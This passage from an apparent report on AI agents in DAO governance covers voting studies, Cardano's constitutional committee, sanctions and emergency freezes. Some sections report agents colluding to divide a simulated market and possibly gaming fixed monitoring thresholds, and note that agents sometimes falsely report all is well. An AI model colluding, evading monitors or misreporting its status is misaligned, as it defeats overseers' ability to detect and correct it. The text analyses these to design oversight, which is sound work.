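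The line is easy to cross without noticing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a member who accepts every recommendation without reading it keeps formal authority over the vote, but the adviser has real authority.

### QOC DAO's three stages

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose moving a DAO from human voting to automatic decisions in three stages. QOC stands for question, options and criteria. Instead of voting yes or no, each participant scores from 0 to 100 how well each option meets each criterion. The system multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results:

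score of an option = sum of (weight of criterion × how well the option meets it)

With invented scores, Tarnbeck's payroll decision might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| New revenue | 50% | 70 | 40 |
| Fit with current products | 30% | 80 | 60 |
| Safety of customers' data | 20% | 40 | 90 |
| **Total** | | **67** | **56** |

The product wins, and its authors can see that voters worry about data safety. But if the weights were 30, 20 and 50 per cent, rejection would win by 69 to 57. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences every later decision, even if agents do all the scoring.

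In the first stage, people score the proposal, and their scores are weighted by their voting power. In the second, AI agents simulate the views of stakeholder groups, such as users or technical experts, and score the proposal on their behalf. Human members see the total and make the final decision. In the third, the agents' total binds the DAO without a human decision.

The design also lets the system discard scores far from the average, as a defence against manipulation. This could discard the score of the only voter with relevant information. Suppose eleven Tarnbeck members scored data safety at 80 and an engineer who had found a flaw scored it at 10. The engineer's score would be more than three standard deviations from the average, far enough for many outlier tests to exclude it.

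Jansen and Verdot have not run any of the stages in a live DAO. They tested the scoring on 102 past decisions of PowerDAO, using three OpenAI models one at a time. The test therefore does not show how people would score proposals in the first stage, or whether they would overrule the agents in the second. The last two rows of the table below, calculated from the same data, show what two trivial rules would have achieved.

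| Voter | Agreed with the DAO | Approved what the DAO rejected | Rejected what the DAO approved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 8 | 38 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 3 | 46 | 76 |
| Approve everything | 68.6% | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Reject everything | 31.4% | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Approving everything would have matched the DAO's decisions more often than any of the models did. The penalty column uses Jansen and Verdot's measure, which counts a wrong approval as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. GPT-5 does best of the three models on this measure, but rejecting everything would do better. The newer models were stricter, but the data do not show whether they were too strict or PowerDAO was too lax, because the test did not include the outcomes of the approved projects.

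### Agreement with past votes

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Lido and Uniswap. Their agent ran on a single small model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The agent collected the proposal, the forum discussion, the votes cast so far, market data and similar past proposals, and chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth.

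The agent's choice matched the token-weighted outcome 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 per cent for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. The agent still matched 91.7 per cent of outcomes when it had only the information available at the start of the vote, so it was not just copying the running count.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, however. The winning option received 94 per cent of the voting power on average. On two-option proposals, the agent matched 99.1 per cent of outcomes when the proposal called for a change to the protocol, but only 63.7 per cent when it did not. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had 60 per cent of the voting power or less, the agent matched 54.2 per cent of outcomes. Its choices in those votes were closer to the majority of voters than to the majority of tokens. On average, 67 per cent of voters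 agreed with it, but they held only 45 per cent of the voting power.

Even perfect agreement with past outcomes would not show good judgement. If a DAO approved a wasteful grant, an agent that voted for it would score a match, and a human who saw the problem and voted against it would score a miss. Every such dissent lowers the humans' score of 76.6 per cent. Past outcomes also reflect the control that proposal authors have over the options. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) likens a proposal's author to the management in a company election, which wins an unusually large share of the close votes. An agent that predicts outcomes well may therefore have learned to side with the author, which would be a flaw in a voter at Tarnbeck, where manager agents write many of the proposals.

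Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices rose after the votes. For protocol changes with two options, prices rose after 45.9 per cent of the options the agent chose and 45.7 per cent of those the DAOs chose. But the agent and the DAOs made the same choice in 99 per cent of these cases, so the two figures were bound to be close. A more informative test would look at the cases where they disagreed, and would follow the funded projects for a year instead of the token price for three days.

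Research on KlimaDAO cited by Jansen and Verdot has the same limitation. An AI adviser matched about 97 per cent of past decisions, and simulations suggested that its advice could raise turnout by around 40 per cent, but only a live trial could show whether real members would respond.

### Small models as governance judges

Researchers can plant a fault in a proposal so that they know the right answer without relying on past votes. *The Cognitive Penalty* (Rizvi, 2026) used this method to test whether a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, could vet proposals against a DAO's constitution. Members of a network can run a model of this size on their own computers, without depending on an AI company.

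Rizvi took ten proposals that Optimism's members had passed and added a "sustainability clause" to a copy of each. The clause let the Optimism Foundation take back tokens from anyone who had not voted for six months, which breaches the property rights in Optimism's constitution. A contested plan to buy back tokens brought the total to 21. The model judged each proposal 20 times with reasoning on, writing out intermediate steps before its verdict, and 20 times with reasoning off, for a total of 840 runs.

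| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposals upheld | 100% | 75.5% |
| Altered proposals struck down | 100% | 68.5% |
| Runs without a valid verdict | 0% | 26.7% |
| Average time | 12.8 seconds | 226.4 seconds |

Rizvi's conclusion that reasoning makes small models worse at this job is broader than the figures support. Nearly all the failures were runs that produced no valid verdict, and Rizvi had capped each answer at 8,000 tokens. When the model reached a verdict with reasoning on, it was right about all 151 original proposals and 137 of 140 altered ones. A higher cap or a second attempt might have removed much of the difference, although either would have taken longer.

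The perfect score without reasoning also reflects only one kind of violation, because all ten altered proposals contained the same clause. The model caught that clause 200 times but might have missed a subtler violation. In the three runs where the model accepted the clause, its average reported confidence was 0.950, compared with 0.946 when it correctly rejected it. Three cases are very few, but they don't support sending a case to a human only when the model reports low confidence.

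How much the delay matters depends on the task. Rizvi worries that traders could exploit the four minutes before an automatic veto takes effect. An Arbitrum vote lasts two weeks, so an adviser that took four minutes to read a proposal would not delay the vote.

### What a thousand votes are worth

Identity checks can stop one owner from casting many votes through copies of an agent, and software can search voting records for accounts that seem to belong to the same person. AgentCity, for example, is designed to detect agents that vote as a bloc. But agents with different, honest owners may still run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

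A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their votes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The variance of the average vote is proportional to 1/n if the voters are independent, but to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n if they are correlated, because averaging doesn't cancel the variation they share. The formula gives the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance.

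With r = 0.2, 1,000 agents count as 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5, independent opinions. Ten agents count as 3.6, and even a million could not exceed 5, because the limit is 1/r. To get more than 5, an organisation would have to reduce r.

This undermines the best-known argument for large electorates, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its reliability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of a thousand is wrong less than once in a billion votes. But if r = 0.2, the thousand are only about as reliable as the five. The match is approximate because the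 formula describes the variation in the vote share, not the accuracy of the majority. If most voters are wrong about a question, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Combining votes from different models adds less accuracy when the models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. It would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the models had erred independently.

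The most strongly correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Choosing the best model from each family left seven models but only 1.9 effective votes, apparently because the best models fail on the same hard questions. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9. Groups of ten simulated human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, so by this estimate human opinions also overlap, but much less. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and some of the models were already old in 2026, so the correlation in votes on budgets could be higher or lower. NDTV Profit reports that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US securities regulator, gave a similar warning about financial firms that rely on AI providers with the same underlying data.

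An average can hide the votes where another opinion would help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses the same formula but argues that it misses value concentrated in close votes, where a single ballot can change the result. Kohli's figures may illustrate this, since the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and those questions accounted for about 251 of the majority's 280 errors. Sending split votes to a human who knew the answers would have caught most of the errors, but the human would have had to review about two-thirds of the questions. The other 29 or so errors were unanimous. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the models had been independent.

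### Choosing the voting rule

The jury theorem assumes two options, but budget votes often have more. Suppose each of Tarnbeck's 12 staff has an agent with one vote, and the agents rank three options: build a payroll product, license one from another firm, or do neither.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Build | License | Neither |
| 4 | Neither | License | Build |
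| 3 | License | Neither | Build |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so building wins with five votes. Copeland's method compares the options in pairs and gives an option one point for each pair it wins and half a point for a tie. Licensing beats building by 7 votes to 5 and beats doing neither by 8 to 4, which gives it two points. Doing neither beats building by 7 to 5 and gets one point. Building gets none, so the winner under plurality comes last under Copeland's method.

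An option that beats every other in a direct comparison is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's method always chooses it if there is one. There may be none, as when a third of the agents rank the options build > license > neither, a third license > neither > build, and a third neither > build > license. Each option then wins one comparison, and all three tie. The charter should therefore name a tie-breaking rule. Ranking every option is also tedious for people who vote often, though not for agents.

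Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, tested several such rules on AI agents in a system called GEDI. In their experiments, ten copies of the same model ranked the possible answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The experiments covered eight models and three sets of questions. They did not include Copeland's method, but did include two other methods that compare options in pairs, minimax and ranked pairs.

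Voting helped some models considerably. On one general-knowledge test, a single GPT-4 ballot was right 75.6 per cent of the time, a plurality vote 82.5 per cent, and both pairwise methods 81.9 per cent. On a harder test with ten answers per question, the single ballot scored 46.9 per cent, plurality 47.3 per cent, and the pairwise methods about 47.8 per cent. Three agents often gave most of the benefit, and most rules stayed accurate until about four of the ten agents were voting at random. The choice of rule mattered much less than having a vote, and the six ranked rules never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points for any model and test.

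These models are now several generations old, and later work is less encouraging about voting. In Kohli's study, giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Across four sets of questions, the best stable method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters. The two studies are compatible because Zhao and colleagues sampled each ballot with some randomness, which a vote among copies can average out, though it cannot remove a mistake that every copy makes.

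Exam questions are also of little help in deciding which rule an organisation should choose, because they have correct answers. Tarnbeck's agents could know all the facts about payroll software and still rank the options differently because their principals want different things. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they do not support using AI agents to replace human judgement in real democratic decisions.

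### A voting agent for every member

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal AI agents that learn from a DAO member's past actions and vote on that member's behalf, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. The agents are meant to overcome voter apathy and make DAOs less dependent on large holders. The Near Foundation, which oversees the Near blockchain, is developing a similar "digital twin". According to MEXC News' *Near Foundation is working on an AI ‘digital twin’ for governance votes*, the first versions would work much like chatbots, later ones would represent large groups, and eventually each member would have their own.

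Arithmetic supports part of Buterin's case. Suppose large holders own 30 per cent of a DAO's tokens and always vote, while the owners of only 10 per cent of the remaining tokens vote. The large holders then cast 81 per cent of the votes. If personal agents raised that 10 per cent to 60 per cent, the large holders' share would fall to 42 per cent, with no change in token ownership.

The people the plan is meant to help are the hardest to represent, because a member who has never voted leaves few past actions for an agent to learn from. The agent would have to fall back on its model's general views. If thousands of agents did that, turnout would look high, but the votes would largely repeat one model's opinion. Written instructions from members would help, because agents whose members want different things should then vote differently.

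BeTrueCore, a project with its own voting system, agrees with Buterin about the problem but wants people to keep casting their own votes, protected by cryptography. Secrecy could free members from social pressure, but they would still lack the time to read 600 proposals.

Another objection is that agents create work. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* draws on research at Metagov, a group that studies online governance, to argue that AI probably just shifts effort from governing to managing the bots. Whether this is right depends on the number of proposals. Suppose reading a proposal takes 20 minutes, keeping an agent's instructions up to date takes six hours a quarter, and the member still reads 15 per cent of the proposals to check votes and answer questions. With 24 proposals a quarter, the agent reduces the work from 8 hours to 7.2, which is hardly worth the trouble.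 With 600, it reduces the work from 200 hours to 36. But for a member who currently ignores every vote, even a well-run agent adds work.

Schneider has since reluctantly come to favour using an AI agent to administer a community's rules rather than to vote. Schneider had long argued that online communities should run on predictable software, with modules for elections, vetoes or juries that members could combine. But such systems proved hard to build, and people found ways to exploit their rules. Schneider now proposes that each community write a constitution in ordinary language and give it to a "constitutional agent" with administrator's powers. The agent would carry out whatever the constitution prescribed, such as a majority vote or rule by one person. Members could change how they govern themselves without a programmer, and the agent could consider values that nobody can express in code.

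Unlike a smart contract, an agent may count the same votes differently at different times. A member could persuade it to accept votes without evidence, as an employee did with Claudius in Anthropic's shop, and a treasury might be at stake. Schneider would allow fixed checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides the agent. That check works only if separate software counts the override vote and enforces the result, because an agent that misread the first vote could misread the second.

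## Changing the charter and the role of a constitutional council

Suppose Tarnbeck's members could change the charter by the same simple majority that funds a product. The founder holds 45 per cent of the tokens and the first engineer 15 per cent, so together they can win any vote. They could pass a rule that only members with at least 100,000 tokens may vote, which would shut out the other ten staff. The founder would then have 75 per cent of the remaining votes and could win any vote alone. The losing side of an ordinary decision can try again next month, but a change to the voting rules can take that chance away. This is the main reason to make a charter harder to change than a budget.

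### Four protections and their costs

The most common protection is a supermajority. If Tarnbeck required two-thirds of the tokens to amend its charter, the founder and the engineer would need the support of two more members. But the founder holds more than a third of the tokens, and could alone block an amendment that all eleven other members wanted. The two-thirds rule must also apply to changes to itself. Otherwise the founder and the engineer could lower the threshold by simple majority and then rewrite the rest of the charter.

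A charter can instead require two votes, say 90 days apart. This defeats a short-lived majority, such as one a buyer assembles with borrowed tokens or one that forms in the panic after a theft. It would not stop the founder and the engineer, who would still hold 60 per cent three months later. At the $100 a day assumed earlier for the charter clause, the wait would cost Tarnbeck $9,000, and far more if the old clause were doing serious damage.

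A charter can also forbid any change to certain clauses, such as one that gives every member a vote. This is the strongest protection, but members who find a mistake in such a clause can only break the rules or leave and start again. Ethereum's users faced a similar choice after the theft from The DAO, and they split into two networks.

The fourth protection is to require the consent of a second body, such as a council whose members have one vote each, so that the founder's tokens give the founder no extra votes there. But the second body may refuse for bad reasons, and no amendment can pass while it has too few members to act.

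Charters often combine these protections, but each one also stops some good amendments. If a good amendment has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three.

### How a council handles a proposal

Tarnbeck's council has two weeks to review the amendment that would let agents sign contracts with customers. It first confirms that the text it is reviewing is the one the members voted on. Then it checks whether the vote stayed open for five days, whether it reached the quorum and whether anyone ineligible voted.

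The council then compares the new text with the clauses that the charter protects. Suppose one clause requires a named person to answer for every promise the firm makes to a customer. An amendment that let an agent sign contracts alone would break this clause, because nobody would answer for those contracts. The council could block the amendment, or return it with a suggestion that a member of staff take responsibility for each contract. A returned amendment needs a new vote, because the members have not approved the new wording.

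The council publishes its reasons whichever way it decides. The proposer needs these reasons to revise a rejected proposal, and members need them to judge whether the council is applying the charter or its own preferences. Published reasons also make it harder for a later council to reinterpret the same clause to suit itself.

Tarnbeck's council reviews amendments before they take effect, whereas many national courts act only after a complaint. On 13 March 2026 Bulgaria's parliament ordered the government to submit a bill on joining an international body called the Peace Council. The government objected, and on 25 June, 104 days after the order was issued, the Constitutional Court of Bulgaria (2026) declared the order unconstitutional because it breached the separation of powers.

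A council has much less work if it reviews only the decisions that members complain about. If Tarnbeck's manager agents drafted 600 proposals a quarter and each review took an hour, the council would need 600 hours to review them all, but only 12 if members complained about 2 per cent. But complaints depend on somebody noticing the breach, and they are little use once the firm has paid out money it cannot recover. Tarnbeck could review every charter amendment in advance and hear complaints about other decisions during their timelock. Neither procedure is fast enough to stop a theft in progress, which is a job for a security council.

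### Cardano's three bodies

Cardano has the best-documented council of this kind in a blockchain organisation, but its members are people and human organisations, so it provides no evidence about AI agents. *CIP-1694*, the specification for Cardano's system, requires at least two of three bodies to approve an action. The first consists of delegated representatives, to whom holders of ada, Cardano's currency, assign their votes. The second consists of stake pool operators, who run the machines that add blocks to the chain and vote in proportion to the ada staked with them. The third is the Constitutional Committee, which has seven members with one vote each.

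| Action | Delegates | Pool operators | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw money from the treasury | 67% | no vote | must approve |
| Upgrade the network (hard fork) | 60% | 51% | must approve |
| Change a technical setting | 51–90%, by type | over 50%, for critical settings only | must approve |
| Amend the constitution | at least 65% | no vote | must approve |
| Replace committee members | 67% | 51% | no vote |
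| Declare no confidence in the committee | 67% | 51% | no vote |

The amendment rule comes from the constitution that Cardano has used since January 2026. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* gives a stricter rule, which requires 67 per cent of delegates' votes and 51 per cent of pool operators' votes, but the constitution does not list amendments among the matters on which operators vote.

The 65 per cent threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it excludes ada whose holders have chosen to abstain. During the vote on the latest amendment, CardanoCube's *DRep Votes* recorded 14.16 billion ada in total, of which 8.39 billion was abstaining. Sixty-five per cent of the rest is about 3.75 billion, just over a quarter of the total.

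Anyone can submit a proposal by paying a deposit, which they get back when the vote ends. The three bodies then vote at the same time, over about 30 days, whereas Tarnbeck's council waits for the members' result. Two-thirds of the committee's active members, not counting those who abstain, must approve the proposal. If nobody abstains, that means five of the seven, so three can block it. Not voting has the same effect as voting against.

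The committee must publish each decision, and a member who finds a proposal unconstitutional must cite the provision it breaches. Nobody can edit a proposal after submission, so the author has to submit a new one to fix a breach.

The committee may rule only on whether a proposal is constitutional. Intersect, which coordinates parts of Cardano's governance, notes in *Cardano CIP-1694 explained* that the other two bodies can replace the committee if it goes further. A 2026 vote suggests that its members do keep to this limit. The committee approved the Cardano Foundation's request for treasury funding for a conference, which meant only that the request was constitutional. The delegates were still free to decide that it was not worth the money. More of them voted for it than against, 135 to 61, but their votes count by ada, and the request failed because its supporters held less than the required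 two-thirds, as The Block reported in *Cardano Foundation cancels 2026 summit after treasury funding vote falls just short*.

### A shutdown and a narrow election

On Cardano's first, interim committee, four organisations held appointed seats and three held elected ones. Elected members took over all seven seats in September 2025. To stagger the terms, three seats lasted about two years and four lasted about one. According to CardanoCube, the candidate with the most votes had first choice of term length.

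Two months later the committee could no longer approve anything because it had too few members. Members had asked for pay, and the delegates looked likely to refuse. One member, the Cardano Atlantic Council, announced that it would leave on 25 November. According to MEXC's *Cardano Menghadapi 'Penutupan Tata Kelola' Pertama*, the council had voted on every proposal during its term and denied that its departure was a negotiating tactic. Its departure left the committee with six members, one below the required minimum of seven, so treasury withdrawals and network upgrades stopped even if the delegates supported them.

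The voters could still repair the committee, because replacing members does not need its consent. Bitcoinist's *Cardano Breaks Governance Deadlock With New Constitutional Committee* reports that they did so in December, with 80 per cent of delegates' votes in favour. Before the member left, Cardano's founder, Charles Hoskinson, had played down the problem, arguing that the system was designed to heal itself as new members replaced those who retired. The seat was filled, but the resignation had stopped most of the organisation's formal decisions until the new member's term began, about 25 days after the old one left. The minimum committee size has since come down to five.

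The next renewal narrowly passed. Four terms expired on 6 September 2026, and the vote to fill the seats needed 51 per cent of pool operators' stake. It received 51.2 per cent, according to Cardano's *Constitutional Committee*. If it had failed, three members would have remained, too few to approve anything. The timing was also tight because of the limit on term length. DRepTalk's *Update Constitutional Committee 2026* explains that the proposal gave the new members the longest term allowed, up to a fixed end date, so the software would have rejected their terms as too long if the proposal had taken effect any earlier.

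In late November 2026 all seven committee seats were full, and the next term was due to end in September 2027. DRepTalk's *Constitutional Committee members* shows that two members, Ace Alliance and Tingvard, had voted on all 93 proposals decided during their time in office. Cardano Curia had voted on 63 of 83 and Phil_uplc on 66 of 92, and voters had re-elected both in September.

### New rules for old proposals

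The amended constitution, which won 79 per cent of delegates' active votes after two earlier attempts, took effect on 24 January 2026. Voting on at least one request for treasury money was still under way. The request, *Cardano DeFi Liquidity Budget – Withdrawal 1*, relied on a separate budget vote, which only the old rules recognised. It also linked to documents that could be altered later, which the new rules forbid. Intersect's *Updated Cardano Constitution* concluded that the request would not comply once the new text was in force.

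That was Intersect's opinion, not a ruling by the committee. Under the constitution, a proposal is subject to the guardrails (detailed limits in the constitution's appendix) in force when its author submitted it. The principle behind that rule, that an author should not have to meet requirements that did not yet exist, counts against Intersect's view. On a literal reading, though, Intersect is right, because the rule covers only guardrails and the new requirements are in the main articles.

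No program could settle this dispute by matching words, since both sides can quote the text accurately. They disagree about whether a protection written for one part of the document should extend to another. Tarnbeck could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to its charter specifying which version applies to a pending proposal.

### Fixed checks and questions of meaning

Cardano's guardrails show how much of a council's work software can take over, because each is marked as enforceable by a smart contract or not. A contract can reject a minimum committee size below three or above ten. Some other limits are just as precise but depend on information the contract cannot read, such as when a setting last changed. A third group requires judgement, including rules that use the word "should" or concern effects that nobody can quantify.

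A contract checks some limits on transaction fees, and the committee judges others. A fee consists of a fixed amount, which must be between 0.1 and 10 ada, and an amount for each byte of data, which must be between 0.00003 and 0.001 ada. For a 500-byte transaction, the contract would therefore accept settings that produce any fee from 0.115 to 10.5 ada. The constitution also requires costs to be "predictable and not unreasonable". The committee has to decide whether 10.5 ada is unreasonable, which depends on what ada is worth and who is paying.

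Even a budget ceiling can be hard to automate. Cardano's constitution limits how much the treasury may pay out in a given period. Checking this limit takes only simple arithmetic, but the constitution marks it as one that the contract cannot enforce, probably because delegates set the ceiling through a type of vote that is recorded but changes nothing in the software. Tarnbeck could store its ceiling and a running total in the payment software, which could then refuse any payment that would take the total above the ceiling.

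If a guardrail's text disagrees with the contract that enforces it automatically, Cardano follows the contract until a vote replaces the contract. This keeps the system predictable, but a programming mistake can overrule the text that the members approved.

### Filtering by label

AI agents could submit more of their own actions to such checks. De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed a filter between an AI coordinator and 30 AI agents with different simulated personalities. The agents played a repeated game in which each gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. The coordinator sent messages to persuade them to cooperate, and the filter chose each message from several candidates. It rejected any labelled "exaggerated" or "misleading", any that appealed to fear, and any with an intensity above 0.8 out of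 1. To test the filter, the researchers added up to three manipulative candidates to each batch.

They scored the results by multiplying four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

ethical cooperation = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

The score was 0.176 with the filter and zero without it. However, the agents cooperated about as often in both cases, at 30.0 and 27.7 per cent. The difference in the score came from integrity, which was 1 for messages labelled factual and 0 for those labelled misleading. The filter used the same label, so it was almost guaranteed to do well on this measure. When the researchers took integrity out of the formula, the filter's advantage disappeared. They reply that treating honesty as essential is a choice of values, which is reasonable, but the test is still an easy one for the filter to pass.

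The experiment did not check whether messages labelled factual were true. The coordinator's instructions allowed only that label for its own messages, so a false message would have passed the filter. The filter takes less than a millionth of a second because it does not read the message. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) presented an earlier design that combined hard limits with a weighted score for manipulation and pressure. In the later study, this kind of weighting led to milder messages but did not measurably improve the main score compared with hard limits alone.

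Deciding which label is right is the hard part for a council. AI models can at least read the text, and AgentCity's design includes an automated compliance check. Rizvi's small model could spot a breach of Optimism's constitution, but it was tested on only one kind of breach. A model could plausibly list the clauses a proposal might breach and draft arguments on both sides. If it also made the ruling, whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions would gain much of the council's power.

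The same concern applies to AI that writes the rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses an automated search to improve the rules of a simulated society. The score that guides the search gives productivity a weight of 0.5 and the share of agents that survive a weight of 0.3, then subtracts a penalty with a weight of 0.2. If the penalty is zero, rules that produce productivity of 0.9 while 30 per cent of the agents die would score 0.66. Rules that keep every agent alive with productivity of 0.5 would score only 0.55. The search would choose the first set because of the weights that people had picked.

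### Written bans and enforced sanctions

A correct ruling must also affect what agents do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) compared a written ban with enforced sanctions in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make the same two goods. In every round they chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could see past output, prices and profits. If each firm concentrated on one good and left the other to its rival, both could earn more at their customers' expense.

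In the first condition, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a fixed "constitution" that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. It could warn an agent, then fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Agents could earn relief from these penalties by competing again. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

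| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairs. The reasoning behind them is that an agent that cares only about profit will comply if:

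chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

If dividing the market earned an extra $1,000 and the program caught it 40 per cent of the time, the sanction would have to cost at least $2,500.

The agents did not always obey. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction. The program looked for the same market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents that colluded in another way could have escaped both the sanctions and the scoring. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They tuned the sanctions in pilot runs, while the ban was a single fixed text, and the agents facing sanctions received updates on their status every round. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better design or the reminders rather than the fines.

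Even so, the gap is large enough to be a reason not to rely on a charter that exists only in agents' prompts. Fixed checks handled detection and punishment here, without a council. People would still have to decide what counts as collusion, set the fines and hear appeals from agents' principals who thought the program had made a mistake. If Tarnbeck's council voids a payment, the payment software has to block it, because an agent might not obey the ruling.

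### The majority's objection

Enforcement makes more serious the old objection that a council can defeat what most members want. On Cardano, three committee members could block an amendment supported by 79 per cent of delegates' votes. The objection is strongest against an unelected council, but it also applies to an elected one, since a committee chosen two years ago can still obstruct today's majority.

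Defenders reply that the council enforces rules that the members adopted and can change. This reply is incomplete for Cardano, where the committee must also approve amendments. If the committee refuses, the majority has to replace it, which takes 67 per cent of delegates' votes and 51 per cent of pool operators'. A majority of 60 per cent of delegates would be too small, and even one of 79 per cent would need the operators' support. The operators have no vote on the amendment itself, but they could protect a committee that was blocking a change they disliked.

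A high threshold for removal can be justified, because if a bare majority could dismiss Tarnbeck's council, the founder and the engineer would do so before they rewrote the voting rules. The threshold for removing a council should therefore be close to the one for amending the charter. A lower threshold makes the council easy to remove, and a much higher one lets it resist a majority large enough to change the rules.

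Published reasons help less when the charter is vague. One of Cardano's principles is that the blockchain "shall not unreasonably spend resources". A committee member who thought a grant was wasteful could cite that principle and turn a disagreement about money into a constitutional ruling. Tarnbeck could reduce this risk by letting its council block proposals only for breaching specific clauses, and by treating broad principles as guidance.

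### Who chooses the council

The opposite danger is a council that never objects because the people it should restrain have chosen its members. If Tarnbeck's members elected the three staff seats by token vote, the founder and the engineer could fill all three. Cardano faces a version of this problem because committee candidates win by voting power, so large holders can influence both the proposals and the committee that reviews them.

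Staggered terms slow this down. Four of Cardano's seats came up for election in 2026, and the other three are due in 2027. A group that won all four could not approve an improper amendment alone, because approval normally takes five votes, but it could block everything, because that takes only three. Staggering therefore protects better against a captured committee that approves too much than against one that obstructs. It does not protect against a group large enough to replace the whole committee in a single vote.

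A badly chosen member's fixed term eventually ends, but Cardano sets no limit on re-election. Members who want another term have a reason to please the voters whose proposals they judge. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, but the council would lose experienced members and voters could no longer reward good work with re-election. Voters who control members' pay can also use it to punish an unwelcome ruling, and the shutdown of 2025 shows what can happen when they offer no pay. A charter could fix the amount before each election, so that nobody sets the pay of a member who is reviewing their proposals.

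Tarnbeck would gain most from a different electorate. If the 12 staff elected the council's three staff members with one vote each, the founder's share of the vote would fall from 45 per cent to 8. Customers or an outside professional body could appoint the two outsiders. Manager agents should not help choose or brief the council, since an agent that wrote both the proposal and the briefing could influence the ruling without holding a seat.

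## Emergency intervention by humans

A vote of Tarnbeck's members takes five days, and a charter amendment takes its council two weeks. Neither process was fast enough to stop a purchasing agent that rented servers at $900 a minute, so the charter lets any two of three named staff freeze an agent without asking anyone first. For this emergency override to work, someone has to notice the problem in time. The power must also end soon after the emergency is over for the override to be safe.

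### From the alarm to the report

The purchasing agent began its loop at three in the morning. Four minutes later, the payment software, which compares each agent's spending with its usual rate, detected the problem and rang the key-holders' phones. Two of them answered, confirmed that no project needed the servers, and agreed to a freeze five minutes after the alert. The freeze took effect a minute later. The members still had to vote on ending it, and someone had to write a report on what had gone wrong.

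The alarm should run outside the agent it watches, because agents sometimes report that all is well when it isn't. Somebody then needs the authority to declare an emergency. A charter can define an emergency by a numerical threshold, such as spending at ten times the usual rate. This leaves little to dispute, but it misses dangers that nobody thought to measure. Key-holders using their own judgement can respond to those dangers, but they may also declare emergencies when there are none. Tarnbeck uses a threshold to trigger the alarm and has people confirm it.

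The key-holders also have to choose what to do, and each of the usual actions leaves something untouched:

| Action | Effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no further steps | Programs it has already started |
| Freeze | The agent cannot move money | Its email and file access |
| Revoke access | Its keys and permissions stop working | Data it has already copied |
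| Roll back | Files or balances return to an earlier state | Emails and payments that have left the firm |

A rollback also erases any good work done since the last copy, and a pause can cause damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, stopping it may leave neither database complete.

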